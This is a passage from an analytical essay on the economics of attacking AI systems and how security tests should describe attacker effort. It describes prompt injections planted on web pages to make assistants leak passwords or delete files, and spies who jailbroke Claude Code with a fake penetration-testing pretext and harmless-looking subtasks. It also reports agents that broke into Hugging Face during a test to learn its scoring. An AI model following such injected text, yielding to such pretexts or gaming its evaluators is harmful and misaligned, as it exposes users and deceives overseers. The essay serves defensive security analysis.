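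Researchers had described this weakness, a form of training-data poisoning, about ten years earlier. In 2008 a group at Berkeley showed that someone who controlled 1% of the messages a free spam filter learned from could make it useless. The spammers were willing to try a known attack on a service with more than a billion users, which a researcher couldn't have done without harming those users.

A tax fraud in China brought in more money. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, two people began defeating the face recognition that protected a local government's tax system in 2018. They bought people's photos and identity details on the black market and turned the photos into videos of moving faces, which the system accepted as live. They then used a shell company to issue false invoices.

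MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million. Chinese press reports gave about the same sum, 500 million yuan, as the total value of the invoices. If the reports are right, the pair earned much less, because buyers of false invoices pay only a small part of the face value. If buyers paid 5%, the pair would have earned about $3.9 million, still enough to pay for 39,000 hours of work at $100 an hour.

This weakness wasn't new either. In 2016, researchers at the University of North Carolina had fooled commercial face-recognition systems with animated models of volunteers' faces, built from photos the volunteers had posted online. The fraudsters' willingness to buy stolen identities and use them on a real tax office gave them an advantage unrelated to skill.

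### Prompt injections on the open web

In 2026 Google checked whether attackers were using prompt injection in practice. Its researchers searched saved copies of public web pages for known prompt injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*.

Many of the instructions that Google's researchers found on web pages were harmless. Some were meant to make visiting AI assistants tweet like a baby bird, and others to make them call the site's owner the best company in its field. The malicious ones were meant to make an assistant send passwords to the attacker or delete the user's files. The Google researchers thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and saw little sign that attackers were using the more effective data-stealing prompts that security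 researchers had published in 2025.

So the attackers had mostly ignored better methods that were free. This fits the theory of the work-averse attacker, though it could also mean that robbing people whose assistants happen to visit a web page isn't profitable. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year.

The survey is good evidence that published techniques were rare on public websites, because a search for known patterns should find them. It is much weaker evidence about new techniques, which such a search could easily miss. It also left out emails, shared documents and private company systems. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets would probably email instructions to that company instead of putting them on a public page where Google can read them.

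### Had anyone lost millions?

The programmer Simon Willison, who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, told The Economist in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". He expected something expensive to happen eventually, and worried that people wouldn't take the risk seriously until then. *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) quotes the article, which gives a typical example from the time. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers realised they could make it swear.

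Two incidents in 2026 came closer to what he had in mind. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a code change, written partly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading program. The package, which the entry links to a North Korean group, gave hackers access to users' money. The entry is a weak source because an AI wrote it from a news article. It gives no figure for the losses and no indication that anyone had hidden instructions for Claude. The model may simply have picked a bad package, as human programmers sometimes do.

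The second incident was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, possibly the largest financial theft ever.

### Five months of work on Binance

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US officials have linked the same hacking campaign, which they call TraderTraitor, to earlier thefts that raised money for the North Korean government. North Korea denies responsibility.

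Binance published its own account on November 3. The table combines details from Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance calls the three employees Engineers A, B and C.

| Date | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got Engineer A to download a tampered developer tool through a search advertisement | Knowledge of who worked on the exchange's wallets |
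| September | Gave Engineer B a fake job interview and a coding "assignment" that contained malware | Control of B's work computer |
| October 20 | Used B's computer and an internal AI tool | Control of A's and C's computers, and a credential from A's |
| October 29, early evening | Used A's credential from C's computer to run a malicious script | Access to the service that approves transfers |
| October 29, from 20:05 GMT | Moved cryptocurrency out of Binance's internet-connected wallets | About $6.3 billion |

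In June, Binance detected the tampered tool, replaced Engineer A's computer and changed the passwords. But the attackers kept what they had learned about A's job and colleagues, and three months later they approached Engineer B, who was looking for a new job. The supposed employer took him through several rounds of interviews. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a video call with the company's "chief executive". An interviewer had also shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win B's trust.

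Binance called the program hidden in the assignment "zero-day malware", apparently meaning that B's security software didn't recognise it, not that it exploited a zero-day vulnerability.

In the first four minutes, the attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP and large amounts of two other cryptocurrencies. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours later, because suspending withdrawals wasn't enough to stop them. Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by early November, which left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion to launder. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports thousands of apparently automated transactions over several days.

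Nobody has published what the operation cost, but even a high estimate is small compared with what it brought in. Twenty people working on it full-time for five months would have spent about 17,000 hours, which would cost $1.7 million at $100 an hour. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks that year. Even if each of those had cost as much as the successful one, which is very unlikely, the total would be just under $100 million, so an attacker with this much to gain can afford to fail dozens of times.

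### What the AI tool did

According to Binance, the attackers used the AI tool in one step of the attack. On October 20 they reached it from Engineer B's computer and used it to get into the computers of A and C. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and afterwards rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

None of the published summaries of Binance's account explains how the attackers misused the tool or calls it prompt injection. The attackers may have hidden instructions in something the tool read on behalf of A and C. Or the tool may have had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, so anyone who controlled B's account could have used it as its designers intended. Or the attackers may have tampered with the tool's ordinary software to spread their malware. Only the hidden instructions would clearly involve a flaw in how an AI model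 behaves. The repair of the access controls is weak evidence that the tool had permission to run the commands, since a company would probably review those controls after any break-in.

Some coverage gave AI a larger role in the hack. The headline of Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, attributes the hack to "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write software from plain instructions. This refers to June, when Engineer A wanted to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing other software. The same trick would have worked on someone who wanted a photo editor. Constantin writes that the attackers used the internal AI tool to take control of the wallets, but they still needed A's credential and another nine days.

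Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks only the tool was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the poisoned download, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and excessive permissions were all classic methods, none of which required an AI model. In his view, people have spent years asking what hackers could do with their own AI but have hardly asked what hackers could do with their victims' AI.

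Segal wasn't part of the investigation, but his description matches what Binance has published. The attackers may still have used AI themselves. Landymore wonders whether they used it to generate the photos and videos that won B's trust, but there is no evidence either way.

Segal also points out that a fake job interview gives the victim a reason to keep quiet. To report a suspicious "assignment," an employee has to admit to interviewing for another job on a company laptop. Segal does not know whether this delayed anything at Binance. But if it works as he describes, the attackers benefit from what the employee has at stake as well as from their own stakes. As inexpensive remedies, he proposes that companies promise not to punish people who report such mistakes, and that programmers open strangers' code only on a disposable virtual computer.

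It is therefore unclear whether Willison's remark still holds. Binance lost far more than millions, and the attackers reached the money partly through an AI tool. But the remark was about prompt injection, and Binance hasn't said that prompt injection was involved. According to webindia123's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool* (2026), the company says that it is still investigating and that outsiders will review the findings, so the answer may still emerge.

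### Spies who hired Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and closed the attackers' accounts over the following ten days.

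Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security company that was testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Hobbyists had been using false pretexts on chatbots since soon after ChatGPT appeared, and anybody with a subscription could have found that this one worked. The group's hacking tools were mostly standard, freely available programs. It invested mainly in the software that handed out the tasks, collected the results and kept the operation running against many targets at once.

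Claude also sometimes gave the attackers false results, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so people had to check its work. A state with a large staff can do this checking more easily than a lone criminal can.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see the conversations. Some security researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same attackers. Anthropic's description of the method is probably reliable, since it had little to gain from admitting that such a simple pretext had worked. Its attribution of the attack to the Chinese state is harder for outsiders to assess.

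### Sixteen million conversations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. Training a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude and doesn't offer Claude in China.

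| Company | Conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic said that the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

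These allegations come from Anthropic, a competitor, and are based on its own account records. The basic method had been public for years. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for which they paid less than $500. The campaigns Anthropic describes were about 300 times as large.

Each account averaged about 670 conversations, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Many of the requests would have been acceptable from an ordinary customer, so there was often no reason to refuse or filter them. The company could recognise the copying only by noticing that thousands of accounts were behaving alike. A tester with one account and a list of forbidden questions wouldn't have found this problem, however skilled they were.

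### New flaws or forbidden combinations?

None of these cases clearly involves a kind of AI flaw that researchers hadn't already described. Poisoned spam reports, animated faces, false pretexts and distillation were all publicly known before the attackers used them, and there isn't enough information about Binance's AI tool to tell. The more original discoveries have come from people with less at stake, such as the researchers who trained a program to beat KataGo and the AISI team behind Boundary Point Jailbreaking. This isn't surprising, since researchers need something new to publish, while thieves can make just as much money with a known method.

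The attackers were willing to do things that testers are not allowed to do. They bought stolen identities, opened thousands of accounts under false names, and deceived a man about a job he wanted. They also continued after a failure. A tester who had infected Engineer A's computer in June would have written a report, and Binance would have considered the problem solved. Companies sometimes let the testers they hire send staff fake emails, but bug bounties normally forbid deceiving employees, and no bounty would let a participant empty the wallets.

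How much a clean test result shows depends on the access the tester had. Suppose the weakness in Binance's AI tool would have taken an expert 20 hours to find, starting from an engineer's computer. A tester given such a computer and 40 hours would have had an 86% chance of finding it. A tester who had to start outside the company, and wasn't allowed to trick anyone, would have had almost no chance, even with 40,000 hours. In the second case, Binance could have paid for 1,000 times as much testing and learned practically nothing about the tool, when it could have provided the missing access for free.

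The public record mostly supports the view that these attackers combined known steps in ways that testers were not allowed to. It can't rule out that well-funded attackers know of AI flaws they have kept secret, because it doesn't include undetected attacks. Binance could hardly have overlooked the loss of $6.3 billion, and Anthropic could read the spies' requests because they went through its own servers. But a spy who used a company's AI assistant to read the company's email would take no money, and one who ran a downloaded model would send no requests to its developer. The campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky uncovered had gone unnoticed for about four years, which is longer than companies have had AI agents worth attacking.

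## Does cheap AI labour change who can find flaws?

A search pays only if the flaw is worth more than cT, the average cost of finding it. The examples so far set c, the cost of an hour, at $100, roughly what a skilled person charges. AI agents can now do part of this work, so c becomes the price of the computing that replaces an hour of that person's labour. The table shows the longest average search that pays at each of three such prices.

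| What the searcher stands to gain | At $100 an hour | At $10 | At $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 (a minimum bounty) | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 250 hours |
| $1,000 (a petty crime) | 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| $25,000 (a large AI bounty) | 250 hours | 2,500 hours | 25,000 hours |
| $5 million (a major theft) | 50,000 hours | 500,000 hours | 5 million hours |

At $10 an hour, the 2,000-hour flaw from the original example becomes worth finding for the $25,000 bounty. At less than 50 cents an hour, it becomes worth finding for the petty criminal too. At every price, the thief can afford to search 200 times as long as the bounty hunter. But if the hardest flaw in a system takes 20,000 hours to find, then at $1 an hour the bounty hunter can afford to look for all of them, and the thief's larger budget no longer helps the thief find more.

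Cheap labour also exposes software that few people use. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which an attacker's profit is the gain per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Suppose each victim is worth $1 and the smaller program takes 500 hours to break. The attacker loses $40,000 if labour costs $100 an hour, but makes $5,000 if it costs $10 an hour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that poorly maintained software, including components that infrastructure depends on, will become exposed in the same way.

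These calculations apply only if an agent can do the work. If finding a flaw requires an idea that no current model would produce, a lower price per hour doesn't help.

### Searching code that holds money

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. A flaw in one may let anybody take the money, so researchers can compare the value of a flaw directly with the cost of the search. Xiao, Killian and colleagues made this comparison in late 2025, in a project with Anthropic, using simulated copies of the blockchains so that nobody lost money.

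An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 searched 2,849 recent smart contracts, each with no known flaws and at least $1,000 available to trade. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two new flaws worth $3,694 together. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and was worth $1,847, a profit of $109.

With only two finds, the long-run cost per flaw could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000, so the study doesn't show whether such searches are profitable on average. The total profit of $218 would also pay for only about two hours of a programmer's work on building the agent. But the researchers used simple filters to choose contracts, and an attacker with better ones would waste less money. Profit also depended on timing, since one of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June.

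Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The researchers had found no way to contact the developer. This is one case, but it suggests that a flaw an agent can find for $1,738 may stay secret for far less than the 6.9 years RAND measured for a private stockpile.

The study is better known for a larger figure, the $4.6 million that AI agents could have taken from contracts that real attackers robbed in 2025. The agents broke 19 of the 34 contracts, but two of those account for 92% of the money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000. The researchers knew in advance that every contract had a flaw, so the $4.6 million can't be used to estimate the cost of searching for flaws. They also found that a flaw's value depended on how much money the contract held and had almost no relation to how complex the code was.

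In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated this test in May with 12 contracts that attackers had robbed more recently. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, broke all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. The researchers calculate that the takings of Anthropic's models had been doubling every 0.7 months. That can't go on for long with these contracts, since a model has already broken them all.

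### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran it about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the cost of the search includes all 1,000 runs. Together they cost just under $20,000, which would pay for 200 hours of human work.

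Mythos Preview's improvement was clearest in writing exploits. Anthropic gave it flaws in the Firefox browser that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Opus had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. It also used a published Linux flaw to take full control of a machine in half a day, for less than $1,000. The professionals RAND studied took a median of 22 days per exploit, or about $17,600 of labour at eight hours a day, though they worked on different flaws.

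These results come from the company that sells the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

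The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite researchers but said the model hadn't found any new classes of flaw.

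The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool and one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one more minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in discovery may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. Either would save time for the people who have to check every find.

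Cheap AI labour changes more for a petty criminal, who gains skills he could never have hired, than for a state with its own hackers, which can already do the same work at a higher cost. But the criminal has to get past the model's safeguards first, so cheap AI labour makes jailbreaks more valuable. If a jailbroken model let a gang do 1,000 hours of searching for flaws at $10 an hour instead of $100, the jailbreak would save the gang $90,000, more than twice Anthropic's top reward for reporting one.

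### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

AI has also made it easier to report flaws that don't exist. The curl project paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026, when it stopped offering cash. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to be correct, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. He blames machine-written reports and people who exaggerate whatever they find.

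Each report occupied three or four members of the security team, usually for half an hour each and occasionally for up to three hours. If a report took 3.5 hours of labour in total, the team spent about 23 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports were right, and 70 hours when 5% were. At $100 an hour, 70 hours of checking would cost $7,000, nearly six times the average reward of $1,220.

The poor reports then mostly disappeared, but the good ones kept coming. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 about 15% to 16% of reports were right again, even though there were twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all the reporters now used AI. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Linux and Firefox, told him they saw the same trend. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him saying that curl received more than one report a day. If 15% of those were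 right, people were finding about one real flaw a week, compared with one a month in the bounty's first five years. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release planned for October would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant.

So people found more flaws in curl after the project stopped paying for them. AI tools improved over the same months, so this doesn't show that money is unimportant. But the break-even condition does predict it, because a credit in a security notice can be reward enough when a search costs a few dollars.

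Much of what AI finds is minor. In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg counted five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were good but that the AI classified bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. He also says that curl now gets very detailed duplicate reports. If bounty hunters and criminals use similar models, they will probably find the same flaws more often. Flaws would then stay secret for less time, and ordinary testing would be more useful against criminals, but nobody seems to have measured this.

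In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored. A task's reward can therefore be enough to make agents search for a flaw, even when no human stands to gain from it.

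### Keeping bad reports out

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has kept its bounty, but in May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and replaced cash with branded merchandise for low-risk finds. It welcomes the use of AI as long as the reporter checks the results. It doesn't generally count a prompt injection as a security flaw if users chose to give the AI tool the material that contained it.

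Since July 27 GitHub has paid the public $250 to $10,000 per flaw, and an invited group $1,000 to $30,000 or more. Finding one critical flaw or two severe ones is enough to qualify for the group. People without a track record can submit at most four reports at first. A severe flaw earns a newcomer $5,000 and an invited researcher $20,000.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models what such barriers do. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. A barrier makes taking part more expensive for researchers but not for attackers, who never submit reports. In the main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to nine. The company spends less on checking reports, but attackers win more races. Whether the company gains overall depends on how expensive checking is. When checking costs nothing, the barrier hurts companies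 with more to lose more, costing a company 0.51 units if a breach does 10 units of damage and 1.18 units if it does 30.

The company may not notice the harm. Each remaining researcher has fewer rivals and searches harder, so the average researcher's chance of finding a given bug first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though the group finds less overall.

The model leaves out bad reports, which are the reason for the barriers, so it can't show whether GitHub's new rules were a mistake. It also assumes that both sides look for the same bugs, and the result can change if attackers have less to gain. Requiring a demonstration looks like one of the better barriers, because a capable AI can easily demonstrate a real flaw but can't demonstrate an imaginary one. This requirement can still go wrong. Oyama and colleagues mention a case in which reviewers dismissed reports of leaked private keys because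 the finder hadn't proved that the keys worked, which would have required an actual attack.

### The same tools on both sides

Making labour cheaper for everyone doesn't automatically help defenders. If an hour costs $10 instead of $100, the thief who hopes for $5 million will search for up to 500,000 hours instead of 50,000. Brady and colleagues' result on testing implies that defenders then need ten times as many hours to make the next flaw that hard to find. Each hour costs a tenth as much, so their bill stays the same, but they have more flaws to fix.

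*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* points to the same difficulty. Its threshold for the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates is vr/c, where v is the flaw's value to the attacker, r is the productivity of the attacker's search and c is the cost of that search. If the search becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold rises tenfold. Finding flaws ten times as fast is enough for the defender to meet it only if repairs don't slow down.

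Repairs have been slowing down. *After Cheap Discovery* cites Verizon's figures on flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. If all repairs slowed as much as that median, a tenfold increase in the discovery rate would raise the product of discovery rate and repair speed only 7.4 times. The number of cases had grown by 78%, so organisations may have fixed more flaws in total while falling further behind. These figures cover only the installation of existing fixes, and they mostly predate the models described here.

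AI can write fixes too, but somebody has to check that they don't break anything and get customers to install them. *After Cheap Discovery* adds that companies tend to fix the easy flaws first, which leaves the ones built into a product's design. A company's list of unfixed flaws can then be worth more to a thief than its source code. Security certificates may also become outdated. Some are granted to products with known flaws because exploiting those flaws would take too much time and expertise, and nobody reviews the certificate when exploiting them becomes easier.

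Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they did from earlier automatic testing tools, because they can search their code before releasing it. But when they wrote, they had reported thousands of serious flaws or were preparing to, and maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. If an attacker needs half a day to exploit it and a typical organisation needs 43 days to install the fix, the attacker has about six weeks to use the exploit. There may never be a fix for a smart contract whose developer can't be reached, or for an AI model that people have already downloaded.

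### What agents can't make cheap

An AI agent that costs $1 an hour doesn't help an attacker who can't reach the flaw. The thieves who robbed Binance had to deceive an employee before they could use the company's internal AI tool. AI can help write the messages and fake the photos, but someone with the right access still has to believe them. It is even harder to replace a corrupt employee, like the executive who sold Trenchant's exploits, with computing power.

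Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of one volunteer. AI agents could presumably keep up many such relationships at once for very little money, but they couldn't make each volunteer trust them any sooner.

Turning access into money is also still difficult. A gang whose money mules can move only $10,000 a month won't earn more by stealing ten times as many passwords. AI does help with one part of this, working out what is worth stealing. In their 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron. For $60 to $100, the models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool that cost $1.50, and with fewer false alarms. The extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than about 40 cents. With smart contracts, attackers don't have to turn access into money, because exploiting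 the flaw delivers the money.

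## How can a test say which attacker it stands for?

Many safety tests report the attack success rate but not the attackers' skill, time or money. The 2% and 96% success rates against one defence in *The Attacker Moves Second* were both correct, but for different attackers. Rates also go out of date. If searching for attacks becomes ten times cheaper, a result that once represented an attacker with $10,000 now represents one with $1,000.

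### Six attributes of an attacker

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker they are worried about before they start testing. The description covers six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table also shows how Zhang rates two invented attackers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
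|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves things the field thought impossible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Complete mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
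| Finance | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Zhang argues that a researcher and a criminal group need different tests, even though a report might call both "moderately capable". The researcher is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has been planning for months. Because the researcher already knows the biology, a test should use trained biologists as participants and measure whether the model helps with planning. The criminal group has five members who want money quickly. They know little about their targets, so a test should measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

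The profile also affects how much a tester should spend. If the attacker has $1 million, a test that uses a few hundred dollars of computing will probably underestimate what the attacker can do. Participants also need time to get used to the test environment, because a real attacker would have had that time.

Zhang compares fixing the profile in advance to practice in medicine and economics, where researchers often publish their analysis plan before they see the results. Without a plan, they could try several analyses and report the most flattering one. Similarly, if a developer's testers fail for three weeks and succeed in the fourth, the developer could decide afterwards that the attacker it worries about has only three weeks. To prevent this, Zhang wants developers to publish complete profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's report how the tests matched them. Outside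 auditors would check both, and a public register would record the profiles before the results were known.

### RAND's five tiers

In 2024 RAND took a simpler approach and put attackers on a single scale. The scale covered people trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for the theft of research ideas.

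The last three columns of the table are rough calculations, not RAND's figures. They assume "several" means three days, four weeks or four months, and "years" means two years. The chances come from the formula used in the earlier examples, for flaws that take an average of 2,000 or 50,000 hours to find.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Hours of work | Finds 2,000-hour flaw | Finds 50,000-hour flaw |
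|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | 24 | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2. Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 160 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | 6,000 | 95% | 11% |
| 4. Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | 180,000 | Over 99% | 97% |
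| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | 3.6 million | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 3,000-hour bounty on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had about half the hours of the third tier. It was a reasonable test against criminals, but it would have had only a 6% chance of finding a 50,000-hour flaw, which a fourth-tier state would almost certainly find. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally productive, but RAND describes the top tier's staff as years ahead of public knowledge, so the real gap is probably larger.

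A single scale makes it easy to compare attackers, but some attackers don't fit on it. Zhang's microbiologist has the budget of the first tier, nearly the patience of the third, and access to a laboratory that many criminal gangs couldn't get into. RAND's third tier has a similar problem because it includes disgruntled employees, who have much less money than a crime syndicate but already have insider access.

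### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Security evaluators rated attacks by effort long before chatbots existed. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators score each attack for "attack potential", which is roughly how capable someone must be to carry it out. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors in this score: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment.

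Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. The table scores the attack with the points from version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation manual.

| Factor | Invented test | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Details of the safeguards, shared in confidence | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Needs an account for three weeks without the developer closing it | 4 |
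| Equipment | Specialised software for sending and grading prompts | 4 |
| Total | | 21 |

An attack that scores 20 to 24 requires an attacker of "high" potential. If the evaluators find no easier attack, they can conclude that the chatbot resists attackers of "moderate" potential, one level down.

If the tester then posts the jailbreak online, a layman can copy it in an evening with an ordinary laptop. The same attack now scores about 1 point, because it still requires brief access to the chatbot. The score therefore depends on what the public knows on the day of the evaluation, which can change overnight for an AI model.

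Adding up the points also hides differences between attackers. If anyone can download a model, access adds no points. A layman who needs more than six months to break it scores 19, all for time. Experts in several fields who need three weeks and custom-built equipment also score 19 (8 for expertise, 4 for time and 7 for equipment). A developer might stop the layman by replacing the model every few months, but this wouldn't stop the experts. Zhang's profile would distinguish these two attackers.

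European certification still uses the method. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also counts how many samples of a device the attacker needs. The equivalent for a hosted AI model might be the number of accounts the attacker loses.

Evaluators can also set the amount of effort in advance. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard that defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task. A pass then means people of known skill found nothing serious in a known time. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the scheme's newer manual, requires developers to describe their own tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Few AI developers do this for jailbreak tests, partly because the details would help attackers.

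### Safes rated in minutes

The ratings for burglary-resistant safes are easier to understand. The American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has people attack a safe with tools. According to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, a TL-15 safe must hold out for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer.

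According to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled attackers work from a list of permitted tools. They succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole, which is too small for most people's hands. For a TL-30 rating they also get power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Safe and Vault Store adds that the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. Few burglars have either advantage, so the rating is conservative.

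The rest of the label describes the attack in more detail. In the classes listed by UL (2009), "TR" adds torches, "TX" adds torches and explosives, and "X6" means the testers attacked the whole body of the safe. Without "X6", a TL-30 rating covers only the door and front, and the back may be much weaker. A buyer can compare the rating with the value of the contents. NCJRS Virtual Library's *Guide to Physical Security* (1980) covers the classes and the insurance factors to consider when choosing a safe.

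An AI developer could publish a similar label, such as "one expert, custom software, details of the safeguards, 40 hours, biology only, English only". Readers would see that the testers hadn't tried French or chemistry.

But a burglar who has learned to open one TL-30 safe still needs the tools and half an hour to open the next, whereas someone reusing a universal jailbreak needs only its text. A label for an AI model should therefore give the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

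### Success against effort

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) criticises success rates for ignoring how much effort an attack took. It instead measures how long the first jailbreak takes within a fixed budget. The test software simulates a malicious user who asks an AI agent for help with a harmful task over several messages. It can try up to ten strategies per task, with at most ten turns each, and stops at the first success.

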